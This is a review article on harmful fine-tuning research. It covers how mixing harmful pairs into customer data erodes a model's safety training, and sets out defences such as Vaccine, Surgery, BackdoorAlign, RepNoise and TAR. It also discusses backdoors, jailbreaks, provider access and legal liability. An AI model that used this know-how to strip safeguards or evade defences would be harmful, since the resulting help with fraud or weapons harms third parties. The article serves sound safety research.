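# Objections to harmful fine-tuning research, and how reviewers judge its attacks and defences

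## What a harmful fine-tuning experiment does

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a large language model's safety behaviour, whether or not the person supplying the training data intends that result. Several research groups independently reported it in the autumn of 2023. Papers on attacks and defences have multiplied since, and so have objections to them. Sceptics doubt that anyone would attack a model this way, that a real attacker would have the access and data assumed in the papers, that the attack would get past a simple filter, and that the published defences would withstand a determined attacker. Most of these doubts concern how laboratory set-ups differ from real products.

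### Safety training and the training that follows it

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, pre-training, leaves the model able to continue almost any text, harmful text included. Safety alignment is later training that makes the model refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. The plainest way to do it is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a wanted answer y, and then adjusts the model's parameters w (the numbers that determine its output) to minimise

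loss(w) = −(1/N) Σ log P_w(y_i | x_i)

where N is the number of pairs and P_w(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer. For safety alignment, each x is a harmful question and each y a safe reply. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works from comparisons between a better and a worse answer, but the experiments described here use the supervised kind.

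That formula has no term for safety, so if the pairs join harmful questions to harmful answers, training the model on them makes it comply, through the same procedure that made it refuse.

Training every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W fixed, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold about 65,000.

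Someone other than the original developer can supply the data for this later training in two ways. One is through a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the provider trains a model on it, hosts the result and answers queries through an interface. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that grew partly out of disputes with peer reviewers, gave OpenAI and Mistral as examples of such providers. The other is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without a provider. The survey and the experiment below both concentrate on fine-tuning services.

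### One experiment, step by step

The survey's basic experiment goes back to *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), a paper by three of the same researchers. They proposed a defence and, to motivate it, first measured what happens without one. They started with Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, in the version without safety training. They did the safety training themselves with BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. They trained the model on the safe pairs 50 times, then merged the resulting LoRA adaptor into its weights.

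The researchers then took the role of the customer, whose task was SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model must label positive or negative. They assembled 1,000 training examples, most of them ordinary SST2 items and the rest harmful pairs from BeaverTails, and trained a second adaptor on the mixture for 20 passes. They repeated this with different proportions of harmful material. As a control, they trained a Llama2-7B that had not been through the safety training on the same mixtures.

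Three quantities describe a run. The harmful ratio is the share of harmful examples in the customer's data:

p = (harmful examples) / (all examples)

The harmful score is a percentage over test prompts that the model did not see in training:

harmful score = 100 × (answers the judge marks harmful) / (harmful test prompts)

The judge here is a classifier released with BeaverTails, and there were 500 test prompts. Fine-tune accuracy measures whether the customer got what they came for:

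fine-tune accuracy = 100 × (correct answers on the customer's task) / (task test items)

This also used 500 items. Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so researchers score summaries by their overlap with a reference summary and have GPT-4 rate answers to general questions.

The harmful score counts every marked answer once, however serious it is. In one example from the *Vaccine* paper, the model recommends a shock collar when asked for the scariest way to discipline a pet dog, and the judge marks the answer as animal abuse. That answer adds as much to the score as instructions for a serious crime would. A rise of ten points therefore shows that the model gave more answers that the judge marked as harmful, but it doesn't measure how much damage those answers could do.

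### What happened as the harmful ratio rose

Huang and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Harmful ratio p | Harmful examples in 1,000 | Harmful score, safety-trained model | Harmful score, no safety training | Fine-tune accuracy, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48.6 | 34.2 | 94.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 49.8 | 65.6 | 94.4 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 52.6 | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 55.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 |
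| 0.2 | 200 | 60.0 | 79.2 | 94.2 |

The safety-trained model's harmful score rises by 11.4 points between p = 0 and p = 0.2, or 57 more harmful answers out of 500. With 500 prompts, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the change in score between zero and ten harmful examples could easily be noise, but the rise over the whole range is too large for that. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changes, so a provider who checked only whether the model did the customer's task would see nothing wrong. This is why the researchers call the attack stealthy.

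Even with no harmful data, the judge objected to nearly half of the safety-trained model's answers. The SST2 training is unlikely to be the main cause, because a version that the researchers had safety-trained with their own Vaccine method scored 43.8 before it was trained on any customer data. The home-made safety training was a weak safeguard from the start, and the table shows it getting weaker. It still had some effect, since the model without it scored 79.2 at p = 0.2.

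In the first row, the model with no safety training has a harmful score of 34.2, unexpectedly lower than the model that had it. The researchers read its answers and found that it was replying to harmful prompts with one word, because SST2 had taught it to reply that way and it had learned nothing else about answering questions. Asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the judge marked harmless. Ten harmful examples were enough to teach it to answer in sentences, and its score nearly doubled. A low harmful score can therefore mean either that a model refuses to help or that it is unable to.

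The score also depends on more than the ratio p. When Huang and colleagues held p at 0.05 and increased the customer's data from 500 examples to 2,500, the safety-trained model's score rose from 49.6 to 61.4. That is slightly higher than the score at p = 0.2 with 1,000 examples, although the larger data set held only 125 harmful examples, compared with 200. More data at the same number of passes also means more training steps, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Even so, p doesn't fully describe an attack without the amount of data and training.

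To explain why the score rises, the researchers tracked the model's loss on its original safety data. That loss was higher after fine-tuning with a larger p, as one would expect if the model were forgetting its safety training. They also measured how far the model's internal representations of the safety data moved during fine-tuning. This shift began to grow at around the 1,000th training step, and the loss began to climb at about the 1,500th. They conjecture that the shift causes the forgetting. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but is fairly weak evidence of cause.

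Llama2-7B with improvised safety training is a poor stand-in for a commercial model, so it matters whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, ran the same design on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had safety-trained before release. They updated all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, and their customer's task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With no defence, the harmful score was 15.1 at p = 0, 27.6 at p = 0.1, 25.8 at p = 0.15 and 28.0 at p = 0.2. Accuracy fell from 67.2 to 65.1. The rise in harmful score isn't smooth, but the score starts much lower than Llama2-7B's and nearly doubles, which makes this the more persuasive of the two results. Llama3-8B-Instruct is still a small model by current standards.

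Neither experiment settles how purely benign data affects safety. An influential early paper reported that safety fell in every benign case it tested. Huang and colleagues disputed this based on their SST2 runs and concluded that the effect depends on the model and the data set. The survey's own GSM8K runs are consistent with that conclusion, since the harmful score rose with training on harmful or half-harmful data but did not rise significantly with training on the maths problems alone.

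### Where a defence can act

The survey sorts defences by when the provider applies them. An alignment-stage defence changes the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage, and the provider has to do this only once. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes how the provider trains on each customer's data, for instance by mixing in safety examples, filtering the upload, or penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. A post-fine-tuning defence is meant to repair the model after the customer's training, for example by finding the parameters most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. Recent versions of the survey add work on pre-training, where developers remove harmful material from the text before the model learns from it.

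Huang and colleagues require a defence at any stage to provide resistance and stability. Resistance means that the fine-tuned model should stay low in harmfulness even after plenty of training on the customer's data, which is measured by the harmful score. Stability means that the model should do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence, which is measured by fine-tune accuracy. Vaccine, an alignment-stage method, lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 at p = 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Surgery, a fine-tuning-stage method, lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's harmful score from 28.0 to 9.3 at p = 0.2 and slightly raised accuracy.

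### From the experiment to a deployed system

These experiments show that if someone trains a particular model on a particular data mixture in a particular way, the model will give harmful answers to more of the tested prompts. We need several further premises to conclude that deployed systems are at risk, or that a defence protects them, and each of the standing objections is that one of these premises is false.

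One premise of a harmful fine-tuning experiment is that someone outside the provider can add examples to the training run and then use the resulting model. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls the data and little else, while the user of an open-weight model controls everything after release. Applying a result from one setting to the other therefore requires an argument.

For fine-tuning access to lead to harm, a customer must either have a reason to degrade a model they are paying for or do it by accident with data they never checked. The experiment's finding holds in both cases, but who is harmed, who is responsible and why a provider has reason to care may differ between the two cases.

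The objection about data is that real uploads don't look like the mixture in the experiment. The researchers put harmful pairs in the training set by hand, and nothing filtered them out before they reached the model. According to the survey, OpenAI and Google began filtering customers' uploads after the first attacks appeared, which made the plain version of the attack less effective. The *Vaccine* paper concedes that ordinary screening would more easily catch a dataset with a high ratio of harmful examples. Defences also depend on data. Surgery, for example, assumes that the provider has a set of harmful questions with harmful answers to train against.

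Impracticality is mainly an objection to defences. A defence can lower the harmful score in a laboratory, yet no provider would run it if it takes too much computing power for each customer or ruins the model's performance on the task the customer is paying for. This objection is weaker against an attack that needs 1,000 examples and a few thousand training steps on a small model.

The last premise is that the attack in the experiment was about as strong as a real opponent's. Results vary with the attack's settings. Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training fell from 9.8 points at p = 0.05 to 3.4 points at p = 0.2. When Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates (the size of each training step) at a fixed p, the undefended model's harmful score ranged from 14.8 to 43.2, although the model with the highest score had also lost most of its ability at maths. If the attack in a paper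 is weaker than a real one, the paper understates the danger and overstates the defence, so it can be good evidence that a problem exists but poor evidence that a defence solves it.

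## Who controls the training, the weights and the deployed model

In the *Vaccine* experiment, the same few people did the safety training, assembled the customer's data, ran the fine-tuning and tested the resulting model with harmful questions. They could do all of this because they had downloaded Llama2-7B. Outside a laboratory, different people control these steps. A result applies to a product only if the attacker and the defender in the experiment did nothing that their real counterparts couldn't do.

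### Four permissions

Huang and colleagues split access into four permissions: safety training, fine-tuning, deployment and inference. Safety training covers how the model learns to refuse, and fine-tuning covers the data, objective and settings of later training. The reading that best fits their table is that deployment means deciding whether and where the finished model runs and what surrounds it, such as a filter on its answers, and inference means sending it prompts. The table below rearranges theirs to show who holds each permission, and adds a last column derived from the others.

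| Setting | Safety training | Fine-tuning | Deployment | Inference | Defences ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service, customer attacks | Defender | Shared | Defender | Attacker | None in principle |
| Open-weight model, user attacks | Defender | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Fine-tuning-stage, post-fine-tuning, filters on the running model |
| Open-weight model, publisher attacks | Attacker | Attacker before release, defender after | Defender | Defender | Alignment-stage |
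| Hosted model, publisher attacks | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Defender | All three; the user can only query the model |

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can use a defence at any stage, because the customer supplies only the data and the prompts. The publisher of an open-weight model has to act before release. It could use Vaccine, which changes the safety training, but not Surgery, which changes the fine-tuning.

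When the publisher is the attacker, it plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The victim is whoever builds a product on the model. If the victim has the weights, they can train the model further to try to remove the backdoor. If the publisher hosts the model, the victim can only send it prompts and look for odd responses.

BackdoorAlign, one of the defences covered by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, works only while the provider controls what reaches the finished model. The provider mixes a few safety examples into the customer's data, each starting with the same secret string of 150 random tokens. When the model is running, the provider puts that string in front of every prompt, which triggers the safe behaviour the model learned to associate with it. Eleven such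 examples brought safety close to its original level with almost no loss on the customer's task. But the method offers little once somebody else is running the weights.

RepNoise is meant for that harder setting. It trains the model so that its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise, which should make the harmful ability difficult to recover even for someone who has the weights. Li and colleagues report that it worked well on the kinds of harm used in its training, but small changes in the type of harm or the learning rate could make it fail. This weakness is much more serious for open-weight models, because their publishers can't keep the learning rate within a safe range as a provider could.

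An earlier version of the survey by Huang and colleagues claimed that methods from the open-weight setting usually extend easily to fine-tuning services. That seems right for defences, since a provider also controls its own safety training. The claim is weaker for attacks, because some edit the weights directly, which a service's customers cannot do. The same claim does not hold for applying fine-tuning-service methods to open weights, because a developer cannot impose a defence that alters the fine-tuning when the user runs the training. Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defending open weights. A user can train harder, or can present a model that was already broken and claim that it came from the publisher's release.

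### A second way to divide access

Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. Some can slip examples into the training data, and some can read and edit the weights. Others publish a LoRA adaptor that people download and merge into their own models. Customers of a fine-tuning service can only upload data and observe the output. Li and colleagues also rank defenders by access, from those who can inspect all the parameters, to those who can inspect only the adaptor or the output token probabilities, to those who can see only the final text.

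Two attackers missing from the table above also fit this scheme. One is a contributor to a crowdsourced data set, who poisons a model without being anybody's customer. The other is the publisher of an adaptor, who had no part in the base model's safety training and may never learn who merged the adaptor. Li and colleagues also treat knowledge as separate from access. An attacker may or may not know the victim's task, the training configuration or the defence in use, so two papers that grant the same access can still assume very different levels of knowledge.

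The scheme describes less well how control changes over time. The publisher of an open-weight model has full access to the parameters up to the day of release, but no power over other people's copies afterwards. Li and colleagues call a full view of the parameters "white-box access", which describes the publisher's access before release but not the lack of control afterwards. The four permissions are more useful for working out which defences are possible.

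### Do the experiments grant access that nobody has?

Critics object that harmful fine-tuning experiments tell us little about fine-tuning services, because they measure what someone could do with powers that no customer has. An experimenter, they say, chooses 20 passes through the data, a learning rate and the size of an adaptor, while a customer sends in a file and gets back the name of a model.

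This objection does not weaken claims about open-weight models, where the attacker controls the training, the weights and the deployed model. Against claims about services, it depends on customers having no say in how the provider trains. Huang and colleagues accept this in the current version of their survey, where they give customers no control over the training or its settings, although their table marks fine-tuning as partly under the customer's control. Li and colleagues make much the same assumption.

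For OpenAI, at least, the premise is false. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for developers, sets out what a customer may specify:

- the method of training
- the number of passes, from 1 to 50
- the batch size (the number of examples behind each update), from 1 to 256
- a multiplier on the learning rate, which must be above zero and has no published maximum

Customers can also start from a model they have already fine-tuned, and can use the versions saved after each of the last three passes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* encourages customers to adjust these settings, for example by raising the learning-rate multiplier if the model doesn't seem to be converging. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers of its Nova models a narrower choice. According to AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026), a digest of an AWS post, they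 can choose one to five passes and set the learning-rate multiplier and the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value.

The 20 passes in the *Vaccine* experiment are well within what an OpenAI customer could request, but four times the maximum for a Nova customer. Customers still don't see the weights or write the loss function, and they set the learning rate by scaling a value the provider picked. The table's entry, "partial control", describes their position better than "no control" does.

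This helps attack papers, because varying the training settings is more realistic than the objection implies. It weakens defence papers that test at only one learning rate on the ground that the provider chooses it, since OpenAI lets its customers choose it. Liu and colleagues' harmful scores varied widely with the learning rate alone, so the assumption could matter a good deal. A provider can restrict the range of learning rates, but the paper should then count that restriction as part of the defence.

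The objection is stronger on deployment. In the laboratory, researchers can query every model they fine-tune, but OpenAI's customers can't. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company first tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. The "no defence" condition in the published experiments has no such step. A high harmful score there shows that the training damaged the model, but not that a customer would get to use it. Whether a customer would depends on how many damaged models the check catches.

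### What providers sell in late 2026

Providers offer three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies the answers to imitate. In preference-based fine-tuning, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt x comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and training minimises

loss(w) = −log σ( β [ log(P_w(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(P_w(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

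averaged over the data. Here P_ref is the model before this training, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. OpenAI lets customers choose β, up to a maximum of 2. Microsoft recommends the method for improving safety, among other qualities, but as with the supervised loss, nothing in the formula distinguishes a preference for safe answers from a preference for harmful ones.

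In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader. The model produces answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI accepts graders ranging from a simple string comparison to a Python script or another language model. The harmful ratio p fits this method badly because it counts harmful examples, and the customer need not supply any example answers.

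The research has concentrated on supervised training. Li and colleagues note that Vaccine and related alignment-stage defences had been validated only with supervised safety training. They also cite an attack by Rosati and colleagues that uses preference feedback, against which existing defences performed poorly.

As for who sells these methods, OpenAI is leaving the market. It has been closing its self-serve platform in steps, which OpenAI sets out in its list of deprecations:

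- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not create new jobs.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timeline, so the timeline isn't evidence that the company judged fine-tuning too dangerous to sell.

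Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform, has instead extended its fine-tuning service. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's Foundry blog, announced that current customers could continue training both models there. In May 2026 Microsoft added reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in what it calls gated general availability, so access is still restricted. When Microsoft described its safety checks in March 2025, it screened the uploaded data and failed the job if it found harmful content above a set severity, telling the customer which categories had caused the failure. It then tested the trained model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment.

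AWS sells fine-tuning through two products, Bedrock and SageMaker AI. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a version from March 2024. Bedrock customers who only want to use a model can choose far newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, according to AWS's *Models at a glance*. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Amazon model and two open-weight models. In March 2026, AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more open-weight models to SageMaker AI (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

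| Platform | Language models open to fine-tuning, by method |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (existing customers only) | Supervised: GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. The interface also takes preference-based and reinforcement jobs |
| Microsoft Foundry | Supervised: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1. Preference-based: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. Reinforcement: o4-mini, GPT-5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Supervised: Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 to 3.3. Reinforcement: Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |
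| Amazon SageMaker AI | All three methods: open-weight models including gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.2 3B and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |

The closed OpenAI and Anthropic models in this table are well behind those the companies now sell for ordinary use. The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and OpenAI is due to withdraw it from its own service on 11 December 2026. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, among its options for supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI is directing its own customers to the GPT-6 generation.

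These arrangements also complicate the table of permissions, which lists a single defender. When Microsoft fine-tunes GPT-4.1, OpenAI has done the safety training and Microsoft runs everything after it. An alignment-stage defence would normally have to come from OpenAI, and a fine-tuning-stage defence from Microsoft. Any proposal to combine the two therefore assumes that the companies will cooperate, which is a stronger assumption than it looks when one research group plays both roles.

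### What follows when a service closes

The claim that anyone with a credit card could upload harmful data to OpenAI can no longer motivate a paper, because new customers can't do so and existing customers won't be able to after 6 January 2027. Until then, the plausible cases at OpenAI are a careless customer and an attacker who already has access to an active account. The closure also limits how long any damage already done there can last. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is removed from OpenAI's service along with its base model, whereas a downloaded model can be used indefinitely.

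None of this changes the finding that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and other companies still sell fine-tuning. If anything, the experiments are now more relevant to the products on sale. Nearly all of them use small open-weight models, which made them look remote when the product in question was GPT-4. But Bedrock now lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A result on such a model is direct evidence about something AWS sells, provided that the experiment uses training settings AWS allows and the paper accounts for any checks AWS applies. Claims about closed models still face the objection that small models may be poor substitutes for them.

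### Two cases that cross the line

A provider might fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then let the customer download the result. Before the download, the provider can screen the data, change the training, repair the model or refuse to release it, as in an ordinary fine-tuning service. Afterwards, the customer has the same control as a user of an open-weight model. The provider can no longer filter the model's answers or add the secret string that BackdoorAlign needs, and the customer can keep training the model. A defence for such a service therefore has to survive this further training, but it would be unfair to require that of a provider that keeps the weights.

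Control of the fine-tuned model also depends on what the customer downloads. A LoRA adaptor works only with the original weights, so a customer who downloads one can run the fine-tuned model themselves if the original model is open-weight, but not if it is closed.

The other case is a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own customers, as AWS does with OpenAI's gpt-oss. AWS is an open-weight user of OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could only have defended the model before releasing it. But AWS is also its customers' provider. It runs the training, hosts the result and, because it has the weights, could even redo the safety training. The same system therefore belongs in two rows of the table, depending on whose defence is in question. Huang and colleagues prefer to study services partly because a publisher seems only weakly responsible for what happens when someone fine-tunes and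 runs their own model. That reasoning doesn't cover this arrangement, where one party supplies the data and another hosts the model, so it is harder to say who is responsible for the result.

However good its defences are, AWS can't stop a customer from making a harmful version of gpt-oss-20B, because the customer can download the original and train it on their own hardware. AWS can still avoid hosting such a model and protect customers whose data is worse than they realise.

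## Why anyone would attack this way, and who is responsible

Someone who can remove gpt-oss-20B's safeguards at home has no obvious reason to do it on AWS's servers under their own account. More generally, it is odd to pay for a model and then make it unsafe. A customer might do so to get the provider into trouble, by accident with data nobody checked, or to get help harming somebody else. Huang and colleagues base their case on the first two explanations, while researchers who build defences for open-weight models cite the third. Each explanation needs its own evidence and makes different people responsible.

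### Framing the provider

Huang and colleagues describe a deliberate attack in which a customer breaks the model's safeguards to collect harmful answers from it. The answers come from the provider's own server, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the provider cannot deny liability and might have to close its fine-tuning service for good.

For this to work, the attacker has to gain from the provider's trouble, as a competitor or a campaigner might. Huang and colleagues attribute the motive to "bad incentives" and describe no real case. The provider also has to be unable to explain what happened, which is hard to believe because it has the training file, the record of the job and probably the prompts, all from the account of the customer who is reporting the misbehaviour. The plan is more plausible if the attacker only wants to embarrass the provider, because a screenshot can spread before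 anyone asks how the model was trained. But that is a risk to the provider's reputation, and Huang and colleagues were arguing about the law.

They extend the blame motive to open-weight models, where a user could retrain a published model, show that it now gives harmful answers, and accuse the publisher of weak safety training. They argue that the publisher is partly liable because it trained the model on harmful text from the internet. Yet they also doubt that a publisher is responsible for what users do with their own copies. These views are hard to reconcile, and the doubt seems better founded than the accusation. The blame motive makes more sense for a publisher who plants a backdoor to discredit a company that deploys the model. An anonymous publisher has little to lose, and the company may be as large as Microsoft.

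### Careless customers

Harmful fine-tuning can result from carelessness, without anyone intending an attack. Huang and colleagues consider this the more common case, which seems right, although they give no count. A company might train a support assistant on years of customer messages that no one has read, and may have no way to screen them. The company then has a worse product than it thinks, and the people who talk to the assistant may be harmed. The provider has a commercial reason to care, since customers expect the original model's safety training to survive fine-tuning.

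The same accident can happen with open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the unintended loss of safeguards among the risks of open-weight release. It adds that a publisher's repairs help only if the people who built on the model adopt them, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for everyone.

A careless customer, however, is a weak opponent who doesn't disguise the harmful examples, choose the most damaging settings or study the provider's defence. Carelessness can therefore justify an experiment that includes some undisguised harmful data in the mixture, but an experiment in which the attacker tries to get past a filter needs a different motive.

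### Wanting a model that helps with harm

Huang and colleagues raise a general objection to research on open-weight models. They ask why anyone would attack their own model, and why the publisher should worry if someone did, since the consequences seem to be the user's own affair.

This objection holds only if no one but the user is affected. Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, reply with the example of a fraudster who fine-tunes a safety-trained open model to write phishing messages. The fraudster does not want to accuse the publisher of anything, and the victims never used the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) consider a similar attacker in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They designed their method, TAR, to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning attacks by training the model against simulated ones. They try to protect both refusals and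 safeguards that keep the model from giving expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

A fraudster would also gain nothing by passing off an already broken model as the publisher's own, because that helps only someone who wants to blame the publisher.

Some publishers evidently care whether others can remove their models' safeguards. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues together with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Under the framework, before releasing a model, a developer should plan for the removal of its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues also give a legal reason to care, which is that a publisher may be failing in its duty of care if criminals can easily adapt its model.

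Huang and colleagues omit misuse from their list of motives for attacking a fine-tuning service, although it applies there too. A fraudster might prefer a service if the provider's closed model were better than anything they could download. But they would leave records with the provider, so the model would have to be enough better to justify the risk.

### Who the law holds responsible

The survey's legal example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have been a poor fit even if it had become law, because it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its central provisions concerned harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A customer getting cruel advice about dog training from a small fine-tuned model is far below both thresholds.

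California has since passed narrower laws. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It penalizes failures in those duties rather than individual harmful answers. AB 316, in force since the same month, applies more directly to modified models. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows evidence about causation and other people's fault, so a provider can argue that the customer caused the harm, which makes it harder for a customer to frame a provider.

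The European Union's AI Act places duties such as technical documentation on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and their duties then cover only the modification. Harmful fine-tuning takes far less. If every example in the *Vaccine* experiment had been 500 tokens long, the customer's run would have processed about 10 million tokens, against the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Someone can therefore remove a model's safeguards without taking on a provider's duties under the Act, because the threshold depends on computing power and not on how the training affects safety.

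Compensation for people who suffer harm is separate from the AI Act's duties. It is covered by the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as its manufacturer. A provider that runs a customer's training job will find it hard to argue that the change happened outside its control, whereas the publisher of downloaded weights has a much better argument. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so an offensive answer alone would not support a claim. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

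The last argument is that the publisher was negligent. Tamirisa and colleagues write that under ordinary American tort law a developer must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. After several years of published attacks, a publisher can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee someone removing the safeguards. But a court would also ask whether a workable precaution existed, and whether the criminal's choices broke the causal link between the publisher and the harm. If Huang and colleagues are right to be pessimistic about defending open weights, a publisher would not be careless to leave out a defence that doesn't work. The remaining precaution would be to withhold the weights, which demands much more of a publisher than changing its training.

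Overall, a provider has more reason to fear a claim from someone its hosted model has injured than from a customer who tried to frame the provider.

### Evidence that people share and use stripped models

The evidence on misuse comes mostly from open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They support this with searches on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and cite research that identified variants built for malicious tasks. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly reports that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

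These findings are better evidence of how many uncensored models are available than of how people use them. "Uncensored" is a broad label. One of the examples that OpenAI researchers cite is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Many people may want a model that refuses less without wanting to hurt anyone. A count of uncensored models includes the ones made for these people, and it doesn't show how often anyone used one to commit a crime.

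The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This refutes the objection that nobody would bother to retrain an open model for a serious crime. It is weaker evidence about language models, because an image generator produces the abusive material itself, whereas someone usually has to act on a language model's text before it causes harm.

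According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced groups pose this risk. But they also note that anyone who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified model, so a single modification may reach many users. The need for skill therefore does little to stop people from using a model that someone else has modified.

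None of this is evidence about fine-tuning services. A paper on these services that cites misuse as its motivation has to explain why the attacker wouldn't download a model instead, which leads to the most serious objection to this line of research.

### Does fine-tuning add anything?

Added risk is the harm an attack makes possible beyond what the attacker could already do by other means:

added risk = expected harm with the fine-tuned model − expected harm with the attacker's best alternative

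The objection is that this difference is close to zero. Someone who wants harmful help can use a model that never had safety training, download one whose safety training someone else has removed, or jailbreak a safe model (get past its refusals with a specially written prompt). If any of these would work as well as fine-tuning, another demonstration that fine-tuning removes refusals is no evidence of danger. The argument holds only if the alternative is equally capable and easy to obtain, and fine-tuning contributes only a willingness to answer.

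Whether an equally capable alternative exists depends on the model under attack. A seven-billion-parameter model without safeguards is no substitute for a much stronger one, so the first removal of safeguards from a new leading open model could matter a good deal, though further copies add almost nothing. For fine-tuning services, the objection has become stronger with time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that can still be fine-tuned are more than a year old. On that estimate, a criminal who wants the most capable assistant should now do better with a recent open-weight model than with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

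Tamirisa and colleagues make the same comparison in their threat model. They assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, because anyone who could afford that could train their own model without safeguards.

Jailbreaks are a serious alternative too. When OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with other models on questions about biological threats, some of those models refused, and the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. People with enough skill could evidently get such answers without fine-tuning a model. But a jailbreak has to work each time, and the host of a closed model can detect and block it. A model fine-tuned to stop refusing complies by default, even for people who couldn't have written a jailbreak.

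The objection applies more strongly to defences than to attacks. Even a perfect defence for one model protects nobody from misuse if an equally capable undefended model is available. Rosati and colleagues accepted this. They assumed that developers would soon stop releasing models above a certain level of ability without safeguards, though they acknowledged that this assumption might be too strong. They also conceded that easy jailbreaks would make a defence against fine-tuning useless, but pointed out that stopping jailbreaks achieves little if anyone can fine-tune the refusals away. This is a reasonable case for working on several defences together, but it means that researchers who study only one of them cannot claim to have prevented the harm.

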